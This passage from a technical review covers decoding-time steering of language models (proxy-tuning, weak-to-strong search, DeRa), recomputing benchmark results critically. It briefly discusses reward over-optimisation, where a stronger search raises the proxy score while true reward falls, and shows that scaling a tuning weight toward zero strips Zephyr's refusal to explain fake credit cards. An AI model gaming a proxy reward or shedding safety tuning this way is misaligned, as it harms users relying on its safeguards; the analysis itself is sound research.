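They used DPO to tune two copies of Llama 2 7B, one on comparisons of helpfulness and one on comparisons of harmlessness. Write H(v) and N(v) for the probabilities that the helpful and the harmless copy give to a token, and λ for the share of the weight that goes to helpfulness. The steered log-probability, before softmax, is

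log S(v) + λ [log H(v) − log U(v)] + (1 − λ) [log N(v) − log U(v)].

Both copies started from the same untuned model, so the terms in U sum to −log U(v) for any λ. If the steered model is that untuned model, the S and U terms cancel, leaving a weighted average of the two tuned models' log-probabilities. Steering a 70B model takes four models in all.

As λ changed, the answers moved smoothly from harmless but unhelpful to helpful but more harmful, as graded by GPT-4. Steering the 70B model improved this trade-off throughout, giving more helpful answers for the same share of harmful ones. The experiment is a favourable case for mixing because it used two copies of one small model, tuned on two parts of the same dataset, and took its test prompts from that dataset.

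### What the 88% consists of

Liu and colleagues tested the same formula on standard benchmarks. They used Llama 2's 7B chat model and its untuned version to steer the untuned 13B and 70B models, then compared the results with Meta's own chat models of those sizes. Every model received the question without worked examples and decoded greedily. They report that steering closed 91.1% of the gap between the untuned model and the chat model at 13B and 88.1% at 70B, averaged over five measures.

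Two of the measures are the open and multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA. AlpacaFarm measures how often a judge prefers a model's answer to a reference answer on open-ended instructions. GSM consists of school arithmetic word problems. ToxiGen measures how often a model continues a list of hateful statements with another one, so a lower score is better. The percentages in the last two columns are calculated from the published scores.

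| Test | 70B untuned | 7B tuned | 70B steered | 70B tuned | Gap closed by steering | Gap closed by 7B tuned alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm | 3.7 | 82.5 | 88.0 | 90.4 | 97% | 91% |
| ToxiGen | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100% | 100% |
| TruthfulQA, open | 53.9 | 81.3 | 85.1 | 79.6 | 121% | 107% |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 42.3 | 55.9 | 59.2 | 68.3 | 65% | 52% |
| GSM | 9.6 | 23.0 | 32.0 | 51.8 | 53% | 32% |

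These scores average 87%, slightly below the published figure. The average combines near-complete success on style and safety with about half of the improvement in arithmetic. A result above 100% on open TruthfulQA offsets part of the shortfall on GSM.

The last column weakens the headline result more. By the same calculation, the 7B chat model alone closes 76% of the gap, and 87% of the gap at 13B, where steering closes 92%. Most of the headline result therefore reflects how poorly untuned models respond to bare instructions, a problem that a chat model of any size solves. Mitchell and colleagues use a scale that starts from the small tuned model. On that scale, steering the 70B model closes 70% of the remaining gap on AlpacaFarm, 31% on GSM and 27% on multiple-choice TruthfulQA. On ToxiGen, the small tuned model leaves no gap to close.

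A better prompt would also raise the starting point. Liu and colleagues mention earlier findings that a carefully written prompt can make an untuned model surprisingly competitive with a tuned one, although such prompts are long and take up part of the model's context window. Giving the untuned model such a prompt would narrow the gap and could change the percentage considerably.

The steered model beat the directly tuned one only on the open-ended version of TruthfulQA. At 70B, 92.3% of its answers were true, compared with 85.8% for the chat model, and 92.8% were informative, compared with 93.8%. Liu and colleagues suggest that steering may preserve knowledge that direct tuning damages. The multiple-choice version gives little support to this explanation, because the steered model scores nine points lower than the chat model there. The 7B chat model also beats the 70B chat model on the open-ended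 version, even though it has no additional knowledge to preserve. The steered model's advantage may come partly from a more cautious style, since a higher guidance weight raises the share of true answers.

Meta tuned each size of its chat models separately, so a fair direct comparison also requires that the 7B and 70B models received equivalent training. If the 70B model's tuning was better suited to arithmetic, for example, part of the shortfall on GSM would come from that difference in tuning and not from the steering formula. Tuning every size on the same examples avoids this problem.

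### Single tasks and code

Liu and colleagues tuned Llama 2 models of all three sizes on about 88,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA and, separately, on about 7,500 GSM problems.

| Task | Size of large model | Untuned | 7B tuned | Steered | Tuned | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 13B | 36.8 | 55.8 | 55.9 | 59.5 | 84% |
| TriviaQA | 70B | 45.2 | 55.8 | 62.7 | 63.1 | 98% |
| GSM | 13B | 6.6 | 40.6 | 43.9 | 51.0 | 84% |
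| GSM | 70B | 9.6 | 40.6 | 53.9 | 67.9 | 76% |

In this study, steering worked best for the 70B model on TriviaQA. The steered model scored almost as high as the directly tuned 70B model and seven points above the tuned 7B model, which fits the idea that knowledge of how to do the task comes from the small pair and the facts come from the large model. The steered 13B model scored a tenth of a point above the tuned 7B model. On GSM, the steered 70B model scored 13 points above the tuned 7B model but 14 below the directly tuned 70B model.

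The steered GSM models also followed the strict format of the training solutions, which put the final answer after four hash signs. More than 99.7% of their solutions did this, although the large models had not been trained on those examples. The small pair can thus make a very improbable token the most probable one.

The results on code were much poorer. The tuned model was Code Llama 7B Python, which Meta made by training Llama 2 7B further on a large amount of code. Liu and colleagues measured how often at least one of ten attempts passed the tests on HumanEval (which they call CodexEval) and on DS-1000, a set of programming questions from Stack Overflow.

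| Test | Size of large model | Untuned | 7B tuned | Steered | Tuned | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 13B | 33.7 | 68.9 | 65.7 | 78.6 | 71% |
| HumanEval | 70B | 62.0 | 68.9 | 70.7 | 89.2 | 32% |
| DS-1000 | 13B | 26.2 | 53.6 | 42.8 | 56.9 | 54% |
| DS-1000 | 70B | 43.9 | 53.6 | 50.6 | 67.6 | 28% |

In three of the four cases, the steered model did worse than the 7B code model alone. Liu and colleagues, who regroup the formula in the same way, suggest that additional general pretraining adds little to a model that has already specialised. Code Llama's training was also much more extensive than instruction tuning. The directly tuned scores show that a larger model learns more from that training, and a 7B pair cannot transfer skills that the 7B model did not acquire.

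### Re-tests by other groups

Fan, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *On Giant's Shoulders*, steered Llama 2 13B on GSM, TruthfulQA, TriviaQA, news summarisation and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Proxy-tuning with a tuned and an untuned 7B model averaged 44.43 across the five tests. The untuned 13B model averaged 29.93 and the directly tuned one 47.79, so steering closed 81% of the gap, close to Liu's results. But the tuned 7B models averaged 44.13 on their own, so adding the 13B model raised the average by 0.3 points.

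Steering with a much smaller pair can lower the larger model's scores. With a 1.1B pair from TinyLlama, a separate project whose models share Llama 2's vocabulary, the 13B model's score fell from 46.13 to 31.48 on TruthfulQA and from 51.25 to 39.88 on MMLU. The tuned 1.1B models scored 29.01 and 37.26, which suggests that the difference transferred some of the small model's wrong answers along with its tuned behavior. On TriviaQA, however, a pair of the same size raised the untuned 13B model's score from 36.44 to 48.74, well above the tuned 1.1B model's 33.66.

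Fan and colleagues argue that a fixed guidance weight is part of the problem, because a small model's tuning is more relevant to some tokens than to others. At each token, their method looks for the weight that moves the steered model as far from the untuned large model as the small tuned model is from the small untuned one. It measures distance by the KL divergence in both directions. The weight usually falls between 0 and 2. The method assumes that tuning would shift a large and a small model equally far at every token, which nobody has proved. It still beat the fixed weight on all five tests and averaged 46.09 with the 7B pair.

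Fan and colleagues say this result closes 96.4% of the gap, but 96.4% is the ratio of the two scores (46.09/47.79). The result closes 90% of the gap as Liu and colleagues define it, or 54% if the gap is measured from the 7B tuned models.

The same distinction matters more when they add the differences from several task-specific models at once. With 7B models they report 86.3%, which is again a ratio of scores, here the steered model's average of 39.42 divided by the 45.68 of a 13B model tuned on all the tasks. The untuned 13B model averaged 37.93, so steering closed only 19% of the gap between the untuned and tuned models. Steering also lowered the TriviaQA score from 36.5 to 22.48. TriviaQA counts only answers that match the reference, and the 7B chat and summarisation models scored about 0.2 on it, so adding their differences may well have put the answers in the wrong form. Mixing thus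 appears to work less well for tasks that need different kinds of output than it did for helpfulness and harmlessness.

Fei, Razeghi and Singh (*Nudging*, 2024) repeated the comparison with three model families, using 200 questions from each of 11 reasoning and general-knowledge datasets. They also tested plain averaging of the probabilities from the untuned large model and the tuned small one, with no subtraction. The table's single-model scores come from the full datasets, so the comparison between columns is approximate.

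| Large and small model | Large untuned | Small tuned | Proxy-tuning | Plain averaging | Nudging | Large tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 70B and 7B | 33.8 | 42.5 | 53.2 | 48.0 | 58.0 | 56.7 |
| Gemma 2, 27B and 2B | 12.4 | 55.7 | 61.2 | 65.9 | 70.9 | 74.4 |
| OLMo, 7B and 1B | 28.9 | 31.3 | 36.3 | 36.9 | 42.0 | 39.2 |

Proxy-tuning closed roughly 85%, 79% and 72% of the gap and beat the small tuned model by 5 to 11 points in every family. These results are better evidence than the 13B tests that the large model contributes something. It is less clear that subtracting the untuned small model helps, since plain averaging did better with Gemma 2 and slightly better with OLMo.

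In nudging, which Fei and colleagues propose, the untuned large model writes the text until the probability of its most probable next token falls below a cut-off of 0.3 or 0.4, depending on the model family. The small tuned model then supplies one word, and the large model continues. This method doesn't use a log-probability difference either. It relies on their finding that untuned models are usually uncertain at the points where a tuned model would choose a different token. Nudging beat proxy-tuning by 5 to 10 points in all three families, although Fei and colleagues chose the cut-off that worked best for each family.

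The percentage of the gap closed can be unstable when direct tuning hardly helps. In one of their datasets, the questions are about whether a coin is still heads up after several people have or haven't flipped it. The tuned Gemma 2 27B model tends to reply that the chance is 50% and scores only 11.3, compared with 7.6 for the untuned model. Nudging scores 42.7, which would amount to closing about 950% of the gap. A single result like this can heavily affect an average of such percentages.

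### Steering across different vocabularies

The addition formula requires the models to share a vocabulary, and the models in all the experiments so far did. Liu and colleagues note that the models need not belong to the same family, and that companies often publish their tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, even when they keep the models private. But in practice, the requirement rules out most combinations of a large model and an existing pair of small tuned and untuned models.

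Liu and colleagues avoided the problem in a test on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 by restricting the answer to one of four letters. Longer outputs were impossible because the interface returned only the five most probable tokens and could not continue a partly written answer. They wanted to update the model, whose training data reportedly ended in September 2021, and tested it on 3,531 multiple-choice news questions from June 2022 to December 2023. They trained Llama 2 7B further on news articles, which raised its accuracy from 28.4% to 37.2%, and added the resulting change in its log-probabilities for the four letters to those of GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 54.2% to 56.5%.

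The gain of about 80 questions is statistically significant, and it is notable because both small models were much weaker than GPT-3.5. But to save computing power, Liu and colleagues had retrieved the training articles by searching for the test questions, so a small model trained on general news would probably have helped less. There is also no direct comparison with tuning GPT-3.5 itself, because nobody outside OpenAI could tune it on the same articles in the same way.

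*Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2026) removed the requirement of a shared vocabulary for the many models whose tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which builds tokens by repeatedly merging adjacent pieces of text. Computers store all text as bytes, each with one of 256 values, so models that predict the next byte instead of the next token all have the same vocabulary.

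Predicting the next token from text that stops partway through a token can give misleading probabilities for the next byte. After "Hello wor", the small model OLMo 2 1B gives the fragment "ld" a probability of only about 0.0005, because "world" was always a single token in its training data and "wor" was never followed by "ld". The method of Hayase and colleagues considers every token sequence that the tokenizer could produce for a longer text with the same beginning, up to the token that reaches or passes the end of the text so far. It groups these sequences by their next byte and adds up the model's probabilities for the sequences in each group. After "hypot", for example, sequences that lead to "hypothesis" count towards "h" and those that lead to "hypotenuse" count towards "e".

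The number of sequences stays small because the tokenization is already fixed for all but the last few tokens. The result matches the original model's distribution over text, except for any probability the model assigns to token sequences its tokenizer would never produce. On English text, OLMo 2 1B scored 0.87 bits per character with this method and 0.85 with ordinary tokens, so the conversion loses almost no accuracy.

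Hayase and colleagues then used the tuned and untuned versions of OLMo 2 1B, from the Allen Institute for AI, to steer Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The steering formula is the same as before, with bytes in place of tokens.

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B untuned | OLMo 2 1B tuned | Llama 3.1 8B steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (win rate on open-ended instructions) | 0.88 | 33.5 | 33.5 |
| GSM | 55.3 | 51.9 | 76.6 |
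| MMLU | 27.8 | 35.2 | 59.5 |

On GSM, the steered model scored more than 20 points above either component, with margins of error below three points. The prompts included five worked examples, which gave the untuned model a fair test, unlike the bare questions in other tests. The result is therefore some of the best evidence that the formula can combine abilities from two models instead of just passing on the small one's. But on AlpacaEval 2, the 8B model added nothing measurable to the 1B model's score. The MMLU gain is harder to interpret because the untuned model scored 27.8, close to the 25% expected from guessing. It had to reason in writing and then choose an answer without seeing an example, so its low score probably reflects trouble with the instructions more than a lack of knowledge. Hayase and colleagues did not compare the steered model with a directly tuned Llama 3.1 8B, so their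 results do not show how much of the gap between the untuned and tuned models steering closed.

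## Experiments that search for text with a high log-probability difference

Weak-to-strong search, the method of Zhou and colleagues, uses the log-probability difference between a small tuned model and a small untuned one to choose among continuations that a large model generates. It does not change the large model's probabilities.

### Chunk-level beam search, step by step

The search has three parameters: W, the number of partial answers the program keeps; K, the number of continuations it samples from each; and L, the number of tokens in each continuation, or chunk.

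1. The program starts with W copies of the prompt.
2. The steered model continues each partial answer in K different ways, by L tokens each time. This gives W × K candidates.
3. The small tuned and untuned models each compute the log-probability of every candidate from its first token, not just of the new chunk, and the program subtracts the untuned figure from the tuned one.
4. The program keeps the W candidates with the highest difference and discards the rest.
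5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until all W answers are complete, then returns the one with the highest difference.

An answer that ends early stays in the pool with its score unchanged, and longer candidates can still displace it.

Suppose W and K are both 2, the small model's tuning favours positive film reviews, and the prompt is "We saw the film on Friday and". After one round, the program has kept "the acting was good", which scores 1.2, and "it was long, but", which scores 0.5. The table shows the second round. All the texts and scores are invented.

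| Partial answer | New chunk | Score before | Chunk's difference | Total | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the acting was good | and the music suited it | 1.2 | 0.1 | 1.3 | yes |
| the acting was good | but the plot was dull | 1.2 | −0.9 | 0.3 | no |
| it was long, but | every minute was a joy | 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.9 | yes |
| it was long, but | I stayed to the end | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 | no |

With W = 1, the program would have dropped "it was long, but" after the first round and never reached the best sentence.

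Best-of-N and ordinary beam search are special cases of chunk-level search. If W is 1, K is N and the chunks have no length limit, the program writes N complete answers and returns the one with the highest difference, which is best-of-N. Setting K to 1 has the same effect, because the program then discards nothing until the end. If L is 1 and the program considers every token in the vocabulary instead of sampling a few, the method becomes beam search for the largest difference. Between these two cases, chunk-level search can drop a bad answer early, which is reasonable because the summed difference estimates the value of an unfinished text, but it considers only text that the steered model has produced.

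That restriction limits how far the output can drift from the steered model's usual text. In each round, a partial answer has K chances to continue in any particular way, so over M rounds the search returns a given answer at most W × K^M times as often as the steered model alone would. This limit is 4 for best-of-4, 2,048 for a 300-token answer with W and K at 2 and chunks of 30 tokens, and about 4.2 million for a 50-token answer with W and K at 4 and chunks of 5 tokens. Most 50-token texts are so improbable that they remain very unlikely even when multiplied by 4.2 million, so the search is very unlikely to return nonsense even without a plausibility threshold. Beam search over the whole vocabulary has no such limit.

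The search doesn't need a shared vocabulary or the large model's probabilities, so Zhou and colleagues could also steer GPT-3.5, which OpenAI offers only through an online interface. They used chunks of 100 tokens for this model because the interface doesn't save earlier computation and reprocesses the whole text at every call.

### Tests with a known reward

Zhou and colleagues first defined a reward for each of two tasks so that they could measure the reward each method achieved. In the first task, the model continues the opening of a film review, and the reward is the log-odds that a sentiment classifier assigns to "positive". A reward of 2 means a probability of 88%, and 4.5 means 99%. In the second task, the model summarises Reddit posts, and the reward comes from a version of Llama 2 7B trained on human comparisons of summaries. On validation data, the sentiment classifier was 92.8%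 accurate and the summary reward model was 73.6% accurate.

The researchers used each reward to label pairs of texts as preferred and rejected, with random errors that follow the Bradley–Terry model. They then trained GPT-2 (124 million parameters) on these pairs, using supervised fine-tuning on both texts of each pair to get the untuned model and DPO to get the tuned one. These two small models steered four pretrained models of up to 8 billion parameters, with W = 4, K = 4 and L = 5. The table gives the average reward over three runs on 1,000 prompts. The best-of-16 figures come from runs with W = 16 and K = 1.

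| Steered model | Sentiment, alone | Best-of-16 | Search | Summaries, alone | Best-of-16 | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 2.13 | 4.04 | 4.84 | −1.70 | −0.76 | 0.27 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.77 | 3.57 | 4.52 | −0.87 | −0.22 | 0.63 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1.86 | 3.12 | 4.05 | 0.65 | 1.08 | 1.61 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.92 | 3.16 | 4.20 | 1.14 | 1.46 | 2.01 |

Search beat best-of-16 in every row, although both methods sample 16 continuations in parallel. Discarding weak answers early and using the samples on the better ones evidently helps.

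On sentiment, however, the tuned GPT-2 scored about 4.6 on its own. With search, only GPT-2 Large clearly exceeded that score, and both Llama models stayed below it, so anyone who only wanted positive reviews could have used the small model. The summaries are stronger evidence, because all the large models except GPT-2 Large already wrote better summaries than the tuned GPT-2, and its guidance still improved them. Zhou and colleagues report that the guided summaries were nearly as good as those from direct tuning.

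They could compare the search with emulated fine-tuning only on the two larger GPT-2 models, because these share the small pair's vocabulary. Emulated fine-tuning did better on sentiment, using a setting equivalent to a guidance weight of 4 under their formula, and the search did much better on summaries. Their explanation is that changing a few words, such as "hate" to "love", makes a review positive, whereas improving a summary requires changing whole phrases. The comparison favoured emulated fine-tuning, because they reported its best result from five weights but used one fixed setting for the search.

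One of their sample outputs continues a review that begins "While I don't consider myself". GPT-2 XL alone generated text about a film on the boxer Mayweather, ending with the judgment that it was "not that good", and received a reward of 0.49. With search, the continuation was about a viewer who enjoys the Godzilla films, and the reward was 5.16.

The best way to divide 16 samples between W and K also depends on the task.

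| W and K | GPT-2 XL, sentiment | GPT-2 XL, summaries | Llama 3 8B, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 16 | 4.61 | −0.20 | 1.68 |
| 2 and 8 | 4.62 | 0.22 | 1.93 |
| 4 and 4 | 4.52 | 0.63 | 2.01 |
| 8 and 2 | 4.36 | 1.01 | 1.98 |
| 16 and 1 | 3.57 | −0.22 | 1.46 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the search should expand only the single best partial answer for sentiment, but keep several for summaries so that it does not commit too early. On sentiment, however, keeping two partial answers did as well as keeping one. Shorter chunks gave better reviews, but medium-length chunks gave the best summaries. The researchers suggest that the score halfway through an answer predicts the final score more reliably in the simpler sentiment task.

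### When a larger search earns less reward

A search finds text with a high score, but the score is only an estimate of the reward. A larger number of candidates makes it more likely that one has a high score by mistake. If the program keeps choosing such candidates, the score can rise while the true reward falls. Researchers call this over-optimisation, and they can check for it when the true reward is known.

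The summarisation results contain a likely case of this. When GPT-2 XL kept one partial answer, the average reward was −0.87 at K = 1, −0.11 at K = 2, 0.15 at K = 4, 0.02 at K = 8 and −0.20 at K = 16. All four steered models did worse with 16 continuations than with 8. On sentiment, the reward rose with every increase in K.

Another possible explanation is that when the search keeps only one partial answer, a wider choice may make it more likely to commit to an opening that scores well but leads to a poor answer. Keeping more partial answers recovered the loss, which fits this explanation but does not rule out errors in the small pair's score. Zhou and colleagues warn that a more powerful search is not always better, because it allows larger departures from the steered model.

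Best-of-N can show the same decline. *AgentRM* (2025), a study of reward models for AI agents, increased the number of candidates on planning problems written in the language PDDL. Results kept improving when an explicit reward model, which outputs a score directly, selected the candidate, but with an implicit reward model they improved up to a point and then got worse. *AgentRM* suggests that the implicit model "may become confused" by so many candidates, but over-optimisation would produce the same curve. The paper tested this on only one task, so it doesn't establish how many candidates are too many in general.

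### Tests scored by a language model

A synthetic reward tests whether a search finds what the reward's designers specified, which may not be what people would like. For a more realistic test, Zhou and colleagues used AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with its own. The length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's tendency to favour longer answers.

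One experiment used two existing pairs of 7B models, Zephyr and Tulu 2, to steer models that already followed instructions well. Each pair consists of a model before and after DPO. The tuned Zephyr model has a win rate of 13.2%, and the tuned Tulu 2 model has a win rate of 9.5%.

| Steered model | Alone | Best-of-N, Zephyr pair | Search, Zephyr pair | Best-of-N, Tulu pair | Search, Tulu pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
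| Llama 2 7B chat | 10.1 | 13.1 | 13.7 | 11.6 | 13.2 |
| Llama 2 70B chat | 16.2 | 17.6 | 19.1 | 16.7 | 19.0 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 22.9 | 25.4 | 27.2 | 22.4 | 26.0 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 34.4 | 36.6 | 37.9 | 36.0 | 39.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | 16.0 | 19.6 | 20.1 | 18.6 | 19.8 |

The two smallest models used W and K of 4 and the others W and K of 2, with N set to match. With 805 prompts, sampling error can shift a win rate by one or two points, so a single gain of 3.5 points is not conclusive. But search beat both the unsteered model and best-of-N in all ten comparisons, which would rarely happen by chance. The margin over best-of-N is sometimes tiny, as with GPT-3.5 and the Zephyr pair, where it is half a point, or about four prompts.

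The results with the Tulu pair are more surprising. DPO had raised the small model's length-controlled win rate by only 0.4 points, from 9.0% to 9.5%, yet the pair raised Llama 3 70B's by 4.7 points. A pair can evidently help to choose between good answers that neither of its models could write. Emulated fine-tuning with either pair, however, left the two Llama 2 models within about one point of their unsteered scores. Beam search for the large models' own most probable answers, without a small pair, made no consistent difference either.

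Scores from a model judge are harder to interpret than a known reward. The tuned model in each small pair was trained on UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 rated the answers, so the search may partly have selected for answers that a model closely related to the judge would prefer. Zhou and colleagues also scored the answers with two separate reward models and wrote that search did best on every measure, but their published scores contain an exception. For Llama 2 70B with the Tulu pair, both reward models gave emulated fine-tuning the higher score, while GPT-4 Turbo favoured search by 19.0% to 16.6%.

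With the Tulu pair, the win rate of Llama 3 70B rose by 7.6 points (from 32.2% to 39.8%) before correction for length and by 4.7 points after it, which suggests that part of the uncorrected gain came from selecting longer answers. The researchers could not reproduce the small models' training at larger sizes, so they had no directly tuned model for comparison. The experiment therefore does not show how much of the benefit of tuning the search captures.

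### Combining the difference with a trained scorer

Several of the same researchers soon replaced the log-probability difference with another score for chunks. In *Inference-Time Language Model Alignment via Integrated Value Guidance*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained a separate network, which they call an explicit value function, to predict the final reward of an answer from each of its beginnings. Training on beginnings avoids the arbitrary scores that ordinary reward models give to unfinished answers.

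Integrated value guidance uses the small pair's difference to adjust the probability of each token, as in emulated fine-tuning, and the explicit value function to choose which chunks to keep. Liu and colleagues tested each part separately on AlpacaEval 2.0, with W and K both set to 2 and chunks of 30 tokens. In their fairest comparison, the small pair and the value function both came from Llama 2 7B and UltraFeedback.

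| Steered model | Alone | Emulated fine-tuning | Search by difference | Search by value function | Integrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B chat | 10.0 | 11.5 | 12.4 | 13.3 | 15.9 |
| Llama 2 70B chat | 16.9 | 17.9 | 18.2 | 19.8 | 21.7 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 19.5 | 19.6 | 22.8 | 26.8 | 26.5 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 25.6 | 25.1 | 28.8 | 31.6 | 30.0 |

The explicit value function was the better scorer for all four models, by one to four points. It was also better in all four comparisons when the pair was Tulu 2, but there it started from a reward model built on the newer Llama 3, which probably gave it an advantage. Even in the fairer test, the two scorers learned from different information, because the value function is trained on numerical rewards and DPO only on which of two answers was preferred.

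The combined method gave the best result in five of the eight comparisons. In the other three, adding the token-level difference gave worse results than searching with the value function alone. Using the value function to adjust individual tokens failed badly. In the Tulu tests, Mistral's average score from one reward model dropped from 2.05 to −8.01. Liu and colleagues infer that the difference suits single tokens and a trained value function suits chunks, but they have no theory to explain this.

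*TreeBoN* (Qiu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) uses the log-probability difference to choose among partial answers and an explicit reward model to choose among complete ones. It starts with up to 128 partial answers, keeps the best quarter after each stage, and samples four continuations from each, so the number of candidates stays the same. The researchers did not use an ordinary reward model for the early stages because, in their tests, its score a third of the way through an answer had little correlation with its score at the end.

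They also changed the score, dividing each token's difference by its position so that early tokens count most. The weighted sum no longer equals the change in value that the proof describes, but it worked better in their tests than the plain sum. GPT-4 preferred the results to ordinary best-of-128 in roughly 60 to 65% of comparisons on four sets of prompts. With 8 starting answers, which took about 6% of the computation, it still preferred them in 55%. Each test used 100 prompts and three runs, so 55% is not far outside what chance could produce. The setting was also favourable, because the DPO model had learned from preferences labelled by the same reward model that made the final choice.

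### Comparisons with explicit reward models

These searches suggest that a developer who can train an explicit scorer should do so, but they usually compare models that were trained differently. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) removed that difference by training implicit and explicit reward models from the same six language models (1 to 8 billion parameters), on the same comparisons and with the same objective. The explicit models compute their score from the network's internal representation of the answer, while the implicit models use β times the log-probability difference.

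After training on UltraFeedback, the implicit models ranked new answers from the same dataset less accurately than the explicit models. They also lost to them more often when GPT-4.1 had paraphrased the answers or translated them into French or Spanish. The implicit models matched or outperformed the explicit models on mathematics and code, which were far from the training data.

In a smaller experiment, Razin and colleagues wrote four answers that agree with a statement and four that disagree, then trained explicit and implicit models to prefer agreement. Both kinds of model ranked the original answers perfectly. On paraphrases of those answers, the explicit models remained at 100% accuracy, while the implicit models fell to about 2%, far worse than guessing.

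An implicit reward model can score new wording poorly because training raises the probability of the exact tokens in a preferred answer. The probabilities at each position sum to 1, so this can lower the probability of a synonym. An explicit reward model computes its score from internal representations, which are similar for texts with similar meanings, so its score carries over to new wording. Razin and colleagues proved that, for one-token answers and fixed representations, an implicit model stays at 50% accuracy on tokens that were not in its training data. This matters especially for weak-to-strong search, where a different model writes the candidates and may phrase a good answer in words that the small pair's training didn't cover.

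The same study also found that a small pair can judge text it cannot write. The researchers trained a 1-billion-parameter model to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. The implicit reward was right on 99.3% of test pairs, compared with 98.0% for the explicit model, although the same model could not produce a single correct route.

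Less controlled comparisons also favour explicit reward models. In *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark that tests reward models on diverse preferences, the log-probability difference from the DPO version of Tulu 3 8B had an average best-of-N accuracy of 31.1%. Skywork-Reward-V2, an explicit reward model that also builds on Llama 3.1 8B, reached 46.6%, and InternLM2-7B-Reward reached 38.2%. Part of the gap may come from the training data, since Tulu's developers were building a chat model and the other two groups were building reward models.

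A pair of models does better when it is trained for scoring. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) trained the difference directly on whether complete solutions were correct, and it outperformed the paper's baselines on MATH, a set of competition problems. Adding labels for the individual steps of each solution brought no further improvement. This fits the proof that the scores of complete answers determine the scores of their beginnings.

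## Experiments that contrast a tuned model with its own untuned version

The steered model can also be one of the pair. If a program adds the log-probability difference to the untuned model's own log-probabilities with a weight of λ, it computes

log U(v) + λ [log T(v) − log U(v)].

Setting λ to 0 gives the untuned model, and setting it to 1 gives the tuned one. Values between 0 and 1 weaken the effect of tuning, values above 1 exaggerate it, and negative values push the output in the opposite direction. Adding the difference to the tuned model with a guidance weight of α is the same as setting λ to 1 + α. This setup avoids the question of whether a reward derived from a small pair of models suits a larger one, but it still requires running two models for every token.

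### Imitating a different KL strength

Developers usually find a good strength for the KL penalty, β, by trial and error. A strong penalty leaves the model little room to improve, and a weak one lets it exploit errors in the reward. Each trial normally takes another training run. In *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) proposed DeRa, a method for trying different strengths with a single tuned model.

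As with a small pair and a larger model, multiplying the difference by a weight is equivalent to dividing the KL strength by it, so a weight of λ imitates retraining at β/λ. Retraining would multiply U(y) by [exp(r(y)/β)]^λ, and exp(r(y)/β) is proportional to T(y)/U(y), so the new probabilities are proportional to

U(y) × [T(y)/U(y)]^λ,

which no longer contains the reward, so the program needs only the two models. The derivation also extends to several rewards, each with its own tuned model and its own weight.

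The result is exact for complete answers if training reached the optimum. DeRa applies it one token at a time, which introduces the same kind of error as in emulated fine-tuning. In the earlier two-token example, retraining at β = 0.5 would give aa a probability of 0.75, while the token-level rule with λ = 2 gives 0.72. For β = 2, retraining would give 0.366 and the token-level rule gives 0.371.

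To test how well DeRa imitates retraining, Liu and colleagues also retrained models at the other penalty strengths. In a toy experiment, they rewarded a small summarisation model only for keeping its summaries within a set length range. DeRa and the retrained models earned similar rewards and produced similar distributions of lengths. As λ rose and the penalty weakened, both earned higher rewards but wrote worse summaries, because the reward depended only on length. Since DeRa reproduces this decline, it can help find the point at which the penalty becomes too weak.

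They then trained a model to summarise Reddit posts at β = 0.1 and varied λ from 0.5 to 10, which corresponds to KL strengths from 0.2 down to 0.01. Google's PaLM 2 compared the summaries of 1,000 posts. DeRa's results suggested that a weaker penalty would work better, and the retrained models confirmed it. DeRa and retraining agreed less closely on how often a model gives the summary that people preferred a higher average log-probability per token than the rejected one, and the gap widened as λ increased beyond 1. DeRa therefore seems more reliable for choosing among settings than for predicting a retrained model's exact probabilities.

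The most practical test used Zephyr 7B, which its developers had tuned with DPO at β = 0.1. On MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions that GPT-4 grades out of 10, the model scored close to its peak at λ = 1 and almost as high at λ = 0.5. Preference tuning often weakens arithmetic, so Liu and colleagues guessed that a stronger penalty would recover some of this ability with little harm to conversation. They retrained the model at β = 0.2 to test this.

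| Zephyr 7B version | MT-Bench | GSM | TruthfulQA | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | – | 36.5 | 43.6 | 59.8 |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 7.37 | 12.7 | 57.5 | 59.2 |
| DPO, β = 0.2 | 7.23 | 30.0 | 54.7 | 61.6 |

The retrained model recovered most of the lost arithmetic ability and kept most of the gain in truthfulness. The six benchmarks include GSM and TruthfulQA but not MT-Bench. Retraining at the chosen strength also avoids running two models at generation time, and Liu and colleagues suggest using DeRa mainly to narrow down the candidate strengths. Averaging the two models' weights instead of their logits also takes less compute, but it performed worse.

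DeRa's output degrades when λ is too high. When a user asked Zephyr how to make a fake credit card, it gave instructions at λ = 0 and a clear refusal at λ = 1, but at λ = 10 the words of the refusal began to run together. PaLM 2 was asked to turn a list of arguments about student debt into prose without adding anything. At λ = 0.011 it added a point about low-income borrowers, at λ = 2 it kept to the list, and at λ = 5 it copied the arguments word for word with stray characters between them. DeRa has no plausibility threshold to exclude such characters.

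### Why a tuned model can prefer the worse answer

Alignment-aware decoding, the method of Berdoz and colleagues, takes λ to its limit and ranks tokens by the log-probability difference alone. Their argument for doing so is that even a perfectly tuned model keeps some of the untuned model's biases. Take two answers to the same prompt, of which y₁ has the higher reward. The formula for the best model gives

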